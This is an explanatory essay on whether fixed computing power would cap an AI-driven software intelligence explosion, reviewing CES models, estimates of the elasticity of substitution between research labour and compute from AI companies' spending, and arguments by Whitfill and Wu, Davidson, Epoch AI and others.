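# Compute bottlenecks in AI research and the substitution of research labour for compute

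## Two inputs to AI research and the ceiling that compute may set

AI systems get better partly because companies train them with more computing power, and partly because researchers find better ways to use the power they have. Gains from better methods are called algorithmic progress, which means getting the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute.

An algorithmic improvement usually starts with a small experiment. A researcher might suspect that filtering the training text differently would produce a better model. She writes the code and uses a cluster of chips to train one small model with the change and one without. If the change helps, her team repeats the test at a larger size, because some tricks that help a small model do nothing for a big one. This work uses both research labour, which is the thinking and coding done by people or AI systems, and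 research compute, which is the computing power that runs the experiments.

AI systems now do a growing share of the research labour, and a company can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow. Getting new chips takes much longer. If the extra labour can substitute for experiments, AI could improve its own software at an accelerating rate on existing hardware, a scenario that forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. If it cannot, the extra researchers will have to wait for compute to run their experiments. Both views are reasonable. The economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) write in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that more labour can replace experiments through more careful design and selection of tests, but that ideas must eventually be tested on a large number of chips.

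### Which compute

"Compute" has several meanings in this debate, and people sometimes misunderstand each other as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses. Experimental compute, which is what "research compute" means here, is used to test ideas. Inference compute runs trained models, including those that work as AI researchers. Training compute produces the next model. Any of the three can become a bottleneck on its own. A company might have enough chips to run a million AI researchers but too few to test their ideas, or it might test plenty of ideas but lack the chips to train a large model that uses them.

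Experiments take up a big part of AI companies' R&D compute budgets. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as experiments.

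Companies can also shift chips between running experiments and running AI coders. Cunningham and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI reported a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference. Chips running AI coders are unavailable for experiments, so a company gets some of its new labour by giving up experiment compute. The calculations below ignore this trade-off and treat the two stocks of chips as separate and fixed.

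Whether AI labour can replace human labour is a separate question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a range of tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only people can. The human-only tasks hold back the rest, so an explosion requires AI both to take over tasks quickly and to become cheaper to run quickly. In simulations over the uncertain inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of draws. But the model includes only inference compute, and Tadepalli states that it does not cover bottlenecks in experiments or training. The 49% figure therefore assumes that experiments never delay research, although a laboratory that had replaced all its human researchers with AI could still lack the chips to test its ideas.

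### A formula with a ceiling

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ = 2, a company minimising the cost of its research uses 2% more compute per researcher. If σ = 0.5, it uses only 0.5% more, because compute is a poor replacement for researchers' work. Inputs are called substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

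The usual formula with the same σ everywhere is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Write K for research compute, L for research labour and F for the effective research effort that they yield together:

F(K, L) = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the importance of compute relative to labour. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a ρ of −0.4 corresponds to a σ of about 0.71, and a ρ of −0.2 to about 0.83. At σ = 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, F = K^γ L^(1−γ), in which adding more of either input always raises output, but by diminishing amounts.

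When compute and labour are complements (ρ is negative), a fixed amount of compute caps the speed of software progress, no matter how many researchers there are or how well they think. Tom Davidson calculates this cap in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Today's compute (K) and labour (L) are both set to 1 and given equal weights, and F is the speed of software progress relative to today. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and F approaches (1/2)^(1/ρ), or 2^(1/|ρ|). This maximum is about 6 times today's speed at ρ = −0.4, 32 times at ρ = −0.2 and 100 times at ρ = −0.15.

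A laboratory would approach the ceiling as its labour grew and its chips stayed the same. With ten times the labour and ρ = −0.4, L^ρ is 10^(−0.4), or about 0.40. The average of that and the 1 for compute is 0.70, and 0.70^(−2.5) is about 2.4, so research would go about 2.4 times as fast. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table.

| Labour relative to today, compute fixed | Speed at ρ = −0.4 | Speed at ρ = −0.2 | Speed under Cobb–Douglas |
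|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

In the top row the three columns are hard to tell apart because, at the starting point, the response to extra labour depends only on the weights, so 1% more labour gives 0.5% more speed whatever ρ is. The value of ρ makes a noticeable difference only once the inputs are far out of balance. At ρ = −0.4 and a thousand times the labour, another 1% of labour adds about 0.06%. It is therefore hard to tell from observation whether there is a low ceiling or none, since a tenfold rise in labour that somewhat more than doubles the speed is about equally consistent with both.

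The ceiling limits the speed of progress, so software would keep improving beneath it, and it rises in proportion to compute. It also depends on the weights given to the two inputs. Davidson treats the weight as a side issue and uses one half throughout, but the general expression for the ceiling is γ^(−1/|ρ|), where γ is compute's weight. Cunningham and colleagues derive the standard result that, if companies minimise their costs, an input's weight at the starting point equals its share of spending. They also cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If research budgets split the same way, compute's weight is two thirds, and the ceilings fall from 5.7 to 2.8 at ρ = −0.4 and from 32 to 7.6 at ρ = −0.2.

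### What an explosion requires

The table takes the amount of labour as given. In a software intelligence explosion, progress itself creates the labour, because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality, A, with this equation:

dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

The constant θ represents general productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at the same time. The exponent φ captures how past progress affects further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, θ A^(φ−1) F^λ. When φ is below 1, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises, because the easy ideas have already been found.

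Whitfill and Wu then suppose that a company builds an AI that replaces a human researcher perfectly and needs c units of compute per copy. The company's inference compute, K_inf, can run A × K_inf / c copies. With a human staff of H, total research labour is L = H + A × K_inf / c. If all stocks of chips stay fixed while A grows, the copies come to far outnumber the humans, and labour rises in proportion to A. Whether the loop runs away then depends on σ.

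If σ is above 1, research can advance with labour almost alone. F eventually grows in proportion to A, so dA/dt grows like A^(φ+λ). If φ + λ > 1, there is an explosion, meaning that A reaches infinity in finite time in the model.

If σ equals 1, F grows like A^(1−γ), where 1 − γ is the weight on labour, and the condition tightens to φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1.

If σ is below 1, F reaches its ceiling and stops responding to labour. Only A^φ can then drive growth, so an explosion requires φ > 1. But if φ > 1, a constant human staff would also cause an explosion, without any AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, and historical evidence supports them. Cunningham and colleagues report that the corresponding number is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

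Much of the literature expresses the same conditions through the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If A grows at a steady rate, then A^(φ−1) F^λ must stay constant, so A grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research effort, and r = λ/(1 − φ). For φ below 1, the condition φ + λ > 1 is the same as r > 1. Under Cobb–Douglas with equal weights, r has to exceed 2, because half of the research input is not growing. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume σ = 1 and include labour's weight as a factor in r, so the threshold for their version of r is 1.

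Daniel Eth and Davidson give a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and each later one takes less time than the one before. The dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress is r = 1, where the number of papers needed doubles each time.

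These conditions describe the very long run and can mislead about the next few years. At σ = 0.95, for example, the inputs are complements, so an explosion in Whitfill and Wu's sense is ruled out unless φ exceeds 1. But ρ is then about −0.053, and with equal weights the ceiling is 2^19, more than 500,000 times today's speed, which is too high to offer much reassurance. Conversely, no explosion could run to infinity, because software must hit physical limits somewhere.

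A large but temporary speed-up therefore needs its own analysis. In the same Forethought report, Eth and Davidson consider a case where software is doubling every month when full automation arrives, and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so this is a fizzle, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Davidson and Houlden also separate the initial jump in speed from what follows. In their scenario, a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Their Cobb–Douglas model predicts that progress would be about 15 times as fast, after a deduction for duplicated work. This result assumes that σ is 1. With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, no amount of labour could make progress more than 5.7 times as fast.

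### The argument from manufacturing

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made the best-known case for a low σ in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They grant that if research effort were the only input, a software-only explosion might be about as likely as not. But they think it more plausible that research needs both effort and experimental data, as complements. They point out that inputs are often complements elsewhere in the economy, and cite the economists Oberfield and Raval, who estimated the elasticity between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. At that value, they write, a software-only singularity would "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

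Davidson quoted this passage in his Forethought note and was not sure where the order of magnitude came from. He tried to reconstruct it from the ceiling. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of roughly −0.4, which caps progress at about 6 times today's speed, and diminishing returns then slow it down. But this ceiling limits the speed of progress, while Erdil and Barnett's claim is about the total improvement.

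The equation for algorithm quality can be used to test Epoch's step to "less than an order of magnitude". Once AI does the research, labour grows in step with A. A 1% rise in A then raises F by labour's current share of the formula, which with equal weights is L^ρ / (1 + L^ρ). Growth keeps accelerating only while this share is larger than 1/r. If labour and compute are complements, the share shrinks as labour grows, and the acceleration ends when labour reaches (r − 1)^(1/|ρ|) times today's level. For ρ = −0.4 and r = 3, that is about 5.7 times. At r = 2 the acceleration never begins, and at r = 4 it lasts until labour has grown about 16-fold. The claim therefore holds at this ρ for any r up to about 3.5. Eth and Davidson's guess for r, before they allowed for fixed hardware, was roughly 1 to 4, so Epoch's step looks sound over most of its opponents' range. At ρ = −0.2 and r = 3, however,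 the acceleration would last until labour had grown 32-fold, and the claim would fail.

The argument therefore depends on σ being about 0.7, but estimates vary widely. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, or σ from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the top speed between 2 and 100 times today's. Erdil and Barnett acknowledged that the evidence was thin. They knew of no good estimate for AI research itself, and they allowed that it might be an unusual field with σ at 1 or higher. Their other evidence was circumstantial. Among the software fields they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter but does not show how far thinking could replace them. Better programming tools had also automated a good deal of research work over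 the years without dramatically accelerating progress. From this, Epoch AI concluded that a software-only explosion was unlikely by default. Davidson doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from AI companies' purchases and got results both above and below 1.

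## Estimating substitution from what AI companies bought

Erdil and Barnett used a value of σ from manufacturing because they knew of no good estimate for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips as prices changed. How far a company shifts towards the input that gets cheaper depends on σ.

Write H for staff, K for research compute, w for the wage and r for the price of a unit of compute. The company chooses H and K to minimise its costs, wH + rK, for a given research effort F(K, H). At the cheapest mix, an extra dollar buys the same amount of research whether it goes on staff or on chips. With the CES formula, that condition is

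w/r = [(1 − γ)/γ] × (K/H)^(1/σ)

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + σ ln(γ/(1 − γ))

The last term is a constant, so plotting the logarithm of compute per worker against the logarithm of the relative price gives a line with slope σ.

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) was 2.58. At that value, a tenfold rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with about 380 times as much compute per worker (10^2.58), and spending on compute rises 38-fold relative to spending on wages. Under Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1), compute per worker would rise tenfold and the split of spending would stay the same.

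### The data

The data cover OpenAI (2016–2024), Google's DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (2023–2024). That makes 25 company-years, although Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations in their regressions. They give each company its own constant, so the slope reflects changes within companies over time. They also assume that AI did none of the research labour before 2025.

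Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from PitchBook, a financial database that does not separate researchers from sales or office staff. Their best wage data come from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. They filled in the rest from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

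Research compute is the weakest of the data series. For each company and year, Whitfill and Wu added up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database and took one third of the total. The fraction comes from a report in The Information that OpenAI spent $1 on research compute for every $3 on training compute in 2024, but Whitfill and Wu applied it to every company in every year.

### Two definitions of the input, two answers

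The formula above treats a unit of compute as equally useful however large the current models are. But some ideas may need testing at close to full size, and full size keeps growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning experiments that use a substantial fraction of the compute of the largest current training run. If T is training compute, a company can run E = xK/T of them. The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Putting E in place of K changes the equation to

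ln(K/H) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) ln T

This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking without extra experiments adds nothing.

| Sample or method | σ, raw compute (standard error) | σ, near-frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
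| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Adjusted compute price | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

These standard errors are probably too small, because the usual method for calculating them works poorly with only four companies. When Whitfill and Wu also allowed for errors in the data, those in the top row rose to 0.66 and 0.42. The raw-compute estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out a σ below 1.

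The same purchases can support both answers. For example, a hypothetical company's training compute grows fourfold each year, its staff grows 1.6-fold, and its wages rise 1.5-fold relative to the price of compute. Its research compute is always a third of its training compute, so it also grows fourfold, and research compute per worker rises 2.5-fold. The company bought more compute per worker as compute became cheaper relative to labour, which gives an elasticity of substitution of σ = ln 2.5 / ln 1.5, or about 2.3.

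The estimate can instead count frontier-sized experiments. Each one needs four times as much compute as it did a year ago, so its price relative to the cost of a worker has risen about 2.7-fold. The company runs as many experiments as before with 1.6 times the staff, so experiments per worker have fallen 1.6-fold. That is much less than the rise in their relative price, and it gives σ = ln 1.6 / ln 2.7, or about 0.5.

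Under either definition of the input, the company's spending on compute rose by about two thirds relative to its wage bill. When an input's share of spending rises, the inputs are substitutes if that input got cheaper and complements if it got more expensive. Both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates therefore rest on the same rise in compute's share of spending, and the purchases alone cannot show which definition is right.

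### What is left to identify the frontier estimate

The near-frontier estimate has another weakness. Because research compute is always a third of training compute, K/T and the number of frontier experiments are constant by construction. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

Because K = T/3, the outcome ln(K/H) equals ln T − ln H minus a constant. The regression also controls for ln T, so only headcount is left to explain. The estimate of σ therefore depends on whether companies had fewer staff when labour was relatively expensive, given the size of their training runs. A σ of −0.10 means that they had very slightly more at those times. Hiring booms could produce this pattern whatever the true σ is, because a company that expands quickly may have to offer higher wages.

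The model also requires the coefficients on ln(w/r) and ln T to add up to one, since they are σ and 1 − σ. The regression the paper describes does not impose this. The paper takes σ from the price coefficient and does not report the coefficient on training compute. If σ were −0.10, that coefficient would have to be 1.10, which would mean that companies shrink their staff as their training runs grow. But staff at Anthropic and OpenAI grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Relative wages cannot explain that growth, because with a coefficient of −0.10, even a tenfold rise in relative wages goes with only about a quarter more staff. The restriction therefore almost certainly fails in these data.

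Imposing it would probably give a positive σ below 1, as in the invented company. The inputs would still be complements, but extra labour alone could speed up progress to some extent. With equal weights, unlimited labour could double the speed of progress at σ = 0.5, but could not increase it at all at σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu offer one argument against the raw-compute version. They write that if it were correct, adding training compute (T) as a control should not change the price coefficient, but the coefficient fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This test has the same flaw, because T is exactly three times K in their data, so any unexplained jump in compute per worker is also likely to show up in T. The control would absorb that jump and distort the price coefficient even if the raw-compute formula were right.

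### Objections from readers

Whitfill and Wu posted an early version of the paper online, and one of several problems readers raised was that the database of released models greatly understates research compute. By the paper's method, OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, yet the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that a constant understatement changes the intercept but not the slope. This is correct, but an understatement that grew or shrank over time would bias σ, because relative prices also moved steadily over the same period.

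Later evidence casts doubt on a constant ratio. Denain and Wu's estimates put other R&D compute at about nine times the cost of final training runs at OpenAI, but only about three times at MiniMax. The company constants in the regression can absorb lasting differences between companies, but nobody has published figures that track the ratio over time. Even the original one third is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates research from training compute. The reported $1 billion was also spread over several years for accounting purposes, and Epoch's own guess for research spending in 2024 is $2 billion.

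Another reader doubted that AI companies minimise costs as the method assumes. He guessed that doubling the researchers at a company like Anthropic would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. A cost-minimising company would then spend about two and a half times as much on researchers as on chips, but he put the actual ratio at 0.28, a ninefold discrepancy. Whitfill replied with the best figures he had, OpenAI's reported 2024 spending of $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute. Those figures give a ratio of 0.7, which cuts the discrepancy to between three- and fourfold. Whitfill accepted the broader point that companies may not face the simple prices the regression uses, since hiring very fast is costly and chip buyers may get bulk discounts.

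The objection with the largest effect on the estimate was that better algorithms also make experiments cheaper. Whitfill and Wu reran the raw-compute regression assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, so that the effective price of compute fell much faster than its rental price. This gave the adjusted estimate of 0.89 in the table, just on the complements side of 1. However, their equation adjusts only the price. Better algorithms also increase the effective amount of compute per worker, so the left-hand side needs the same adjustment. If the trends were steady, making both adjustments would give a σ of about 1.5, so the 0.89 is weak evidence that the inputs are complements.

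This objection also affects what a low σ would imply. If better algorithms let the same chips run both more experiments and more AI researchers, the two inputs grow together, and an explosion is possible even if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu agreed that this holds for raw compute. It does not directly apply to near-frontier experiments, because companies also use the better algorithms to train more capable frontier models, which cancels the gain. A company could avoid this by holding its models' capability fixed for a while.

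Whitfill and Wu initially leaned towards the frontier version and took the evidence as a modest sign that compute could be a serious bottleneck. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that the limited data rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but that it is unclear whether they do.

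### Working from spending shares

In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill asked how much software progress OpenAI got for its growing research inputs, rather than trying to estimate σ. They weighted compute by its share of research spending. The salary and compute figures for 2024 give a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, but including their equity and a broader set of R&D costs, raises it to about 75%. Ho and Whitfill settled on 67%.

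From late 2022 onwards, by their estimates, OpenAI's compute grew at 1.3 a year in log terms (about 3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (about 2.3-fold). Software efficiency across the field grew at 1.1, or threefold. If software progress is steady, the returns to research are the growth of software divided by the weighted growth of the inputs:

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is almost exactly at the threshold of 1 for an explosion driven by research effort as a whole. But if the stock of chips is fixed, only labour grows. Labour has a weight of one third under Cobb–Douglas, so the effective return falls to about 0.32, well below the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from counts of published papers in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. Those central estimates were above 1, with very wide uncertainty, but the same correction brings them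 all below 1.

The result for OpenAI holds even if the estimated rate of software progress is quite far off. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold. At tenfold, r would be about 2 and the corrected figure about 0.67. Software would have to improve roughly 30-fold a year for the corrected figure to reach 1. The assumption that σ equals 1 matters more. If labour and compute are substitutes, the correction eventually stops applying and r stays near the threshold. If they are complements, labour's weight falls below one third as AI researchers multiply.

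The input data cover OpenAI's staff and chips but omit the academic research the company also draws on, whose inputs have probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also doubted that a model built for economies growing a few percent a year works when research inputs rise by orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the model implies that enough researchers could produce unlimited progress almost at once, even though experiments take time to run.

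### Why they ask for experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded that researchers had already learned most of what they could from existing data. Wages, staff, chips and training runs all grew together over the past decade, so their effects are very hard to separate. They proposed giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each achieves. They also wanted scaling experiments, which test whether an algorithm found in small training runs still helps in large ones. If it usually does, a laboratory can do most of its research with little compute. But a test at frontier scale needs as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

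As cheaper options, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomise the amount of AI labour instead of human labour, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

No survey of managers could reliably distinguish Cobb–Douglas from ρ = −0.4 by asking about a doubling of researchers, because with equal weights this speeds up research by 41% in the first case and 38% in the second. Larger differences in budgets would be more informative. A team that kept all its staff but only a hundredth of its compute would work at 10% of its former speed under Cobb–Douglas and at about 4% at ρ = −0.4.

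### If compute were the only input

The extreme case is to leave labour out. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assumed that algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute and on the progress already made. They note that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. They wanted to forecast how slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities.

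They measured capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. At 50% reliability, it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to that of experimental compute. If both kinds of compute grow at the same rate, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon.

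As a partial check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same algorithms. Those trained with ten times as much compute had time horizons almost three times as long, and the relationship was roughly linear on logarithmic scales, with some levelling off at the highest compute levels. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the assumption that algorithmic progress comes from compute alone.

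The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which the growth of compute slows from about 2028. The projected slowdown delays AI agents from reaching a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability by seven years. It had not begun by November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed compute spending as growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

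In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model and found that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. They appear to have swapped the weights, giving labour the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill had given to compute. Correcting this would bring the figure slightly closer to 50%. Neither version includes AI researchers, whose numbers could keep rising as software improved even if the company bought no more chips.

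## Whether better thinking can replace large experiments

Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers depending on whether they treated compute or near-frontier experiments as the scarce input, and they could not tell from companies' spending which assumption was right. The debate therefore depends largely on how AI research works. Davidson makes the most detailed case that thinking can replace experiments in a Forethought note of April 2025. He argues that σ is probably higher in AI research than in manufacturing, so compute would hold back an intelligence explosion only in its later stages.

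### What factory estimates leave out

Most estimates of σ measure how output responds over a short period when firms get more labour but no more capital. Longer-run estimates tend to be higher, and Cobb–Douglas describes long-run economic growth well. The economist Chad Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms at first lack the equipment to use extra workers but later invent production methods that suit them. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could make this adjustment in days or weeks. But new research methods need testing. For example, a laboratory that wants to rely on smaller experiments must first use some of its scarce chips to check that they predict the results of larger ones.

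The estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more. This is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, though the true one could be lower or higher.

Factory data also show the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a sixfold speed-up, slightly above the 5.7-fold maximum for unlimited labour when ρ = −0.4. However, a company of median researchers is a lower starting point than today's companies, and eight guesses are weak evidence.

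Greater ability raises the ceiling only if it makes each experiment more valuable. Researchers who learn twice as much from every run have in effect doubled K, which doubles the ceiling. A sceptic can reply that the formula already covers any other gain in ability by counting a brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones, which leaves the ceiling unchanged. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* makes the related sceptical argument that running AI researchers takes chips away from experiments, so a company short of experimental compute should run none if their ideas are no better than those of the best humans.

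Davidson thinks researchers could get much more out of each experiment by running smaller tests, designing them better, stopping failing ones early and optimising every part of the software. A washing-machine factory has no real counterpart to running a smaller experiment. He therefore finds a ceiling below 10 times today's speed implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which would exclude almost all the economists' estimates. But this is his judgement, formed partly by talking to AI researchers, and he grants that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

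He also points out that AI companies need only one workable route to better AI. If architecture research needs huge experiments, they might make more progress with better training data or better software around the model. But if the routes that need less compute lead to only small improvements, a company will still need the ones that require huge experiments.

### Cheaper experiments and larger models

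Like Whitfill and Wu's readers, Davidson had argued that better algorithms let a fixed stock of chips run more experiments. Better algorithms do not increase the number of near-frontier experiments the chips can run, but he doubts that research depends on those.

Davidson argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from tests that use ever smaller fractions of a company's compute. He adds that the largest training runs grew much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. One reader objected that the number of such experiments could have held steady within each company. A company that raises its budget per model from $1 million to $100 million can still spend $50 million on 500 tests, each a thousandth of the size of the full run. Davidson thought that companies had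 scaled up training faster than their total compute, but he was not confident. Even if he is right, growth in the number of researchers may have made up for the lost experiments. The history therefore counts against a σ of zero but is compatible with 0.7.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the research that introduced them. About half needed no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s, a standard AI chip. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. The compute used to train leading models grew about fourfold a year, so the experiments were shrinking relative to those training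 runs.

This supports Davidson's argument, but the evidence has two large gaps. Barnett did not count failed experiments or later tests at larger scale, and those later tests may make up most of companies' near-frontier work.

### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

Another reader of Davidson's note objected to the CES formula itself. By the reader's rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, while research labour had grown by three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, the reader argued, one of them should have become almost useless.

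On those figures, compute per researcher rose roughly 30,000-fold. Suppose that compute and labour mattered equally in 2012 and that ρ is −0.4. The formula then implies that 1% more compute today would speed up research by less than 0.02%, so companies would have little reason to buy chips for experiments. If the two matter equally today, extra researchers would have contributed almost nothing in 2012. A low σ therefore fits only if compute and labour happen to be balanced now, which would be quite a coincidence. The problem is milder at ρ = −0.2, where the scarcer input's share would have been about 89% instead of 98%.

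Falling chip prices explain only a small part of the rise. Companies buy more of an input as it gets cheaper, even when σ is low. Barnett estimates that computing performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, or 30-fold over 13 years. Even if researchers' wages also rose tenfold, compute per researcher would rise only about 54-fold with a σ of 0.7.

Davidson accepted this objection for raw compute and took it as further evidence that ρ is above −0.2. He thought it was much weaker against the near-frontier version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has probably stayed flat or fallen slightly. He guessed that labour, adjusted for quality and duplicated work, had grown about tenfold. At ρ = −0.4, that growth would lower labour's share from 50% to 28%, so extra researchers would still be useful.

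The same reader imagined a company with OpenAI's chips but a staff of aliens who think a tenth as fast as humans, the best of them only as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. This thought experiment also applies to the near-frontier version. The reader guessed that the company would progress perhaps ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd for the benefits of better labour to run out exactly at the level of OpenAI's present staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. A sceptic could answer that the aliens would have more chips than they could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more.

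### Did the biggest advances need the biggest runs?

If the benefits of the best ideas appear only in large models, researchers who work on small ones will miss them, however careful they are. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab), argued in a 2025 guest post for Epoch AI that the best ideas have historically followed this pattern. His post is based on a paper by Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025). *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares innovations by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. It classes an innovation as compute-dependent if most of the benefit appears only at large scale.

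The XLab team took one set of gains from published results. For the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, they compared how much compute it and older systems needed to translate equally well. They also trained small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), adding one innovation at a time.

| Innovation | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
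|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts (runs only part of the model on each word) | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention (compares each word with fewer others) | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | Dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings (encode word order) | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
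| Layer normalisation (steadies training) | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |

The published results fit Josephson's claim, but the experiments add little support for it. The team did not test the two innovations with the largest gains, and neither of the compute-dependent innovations they tested beat the baseline at either model size. One of these, multi-query attention, mainly reduces the resources needed to run a finished model, which the tests did not measure. The supposedly independent innovations also did worse in the larger model. Combined with FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the same calculations, they gave a gain of 3.5 in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger.

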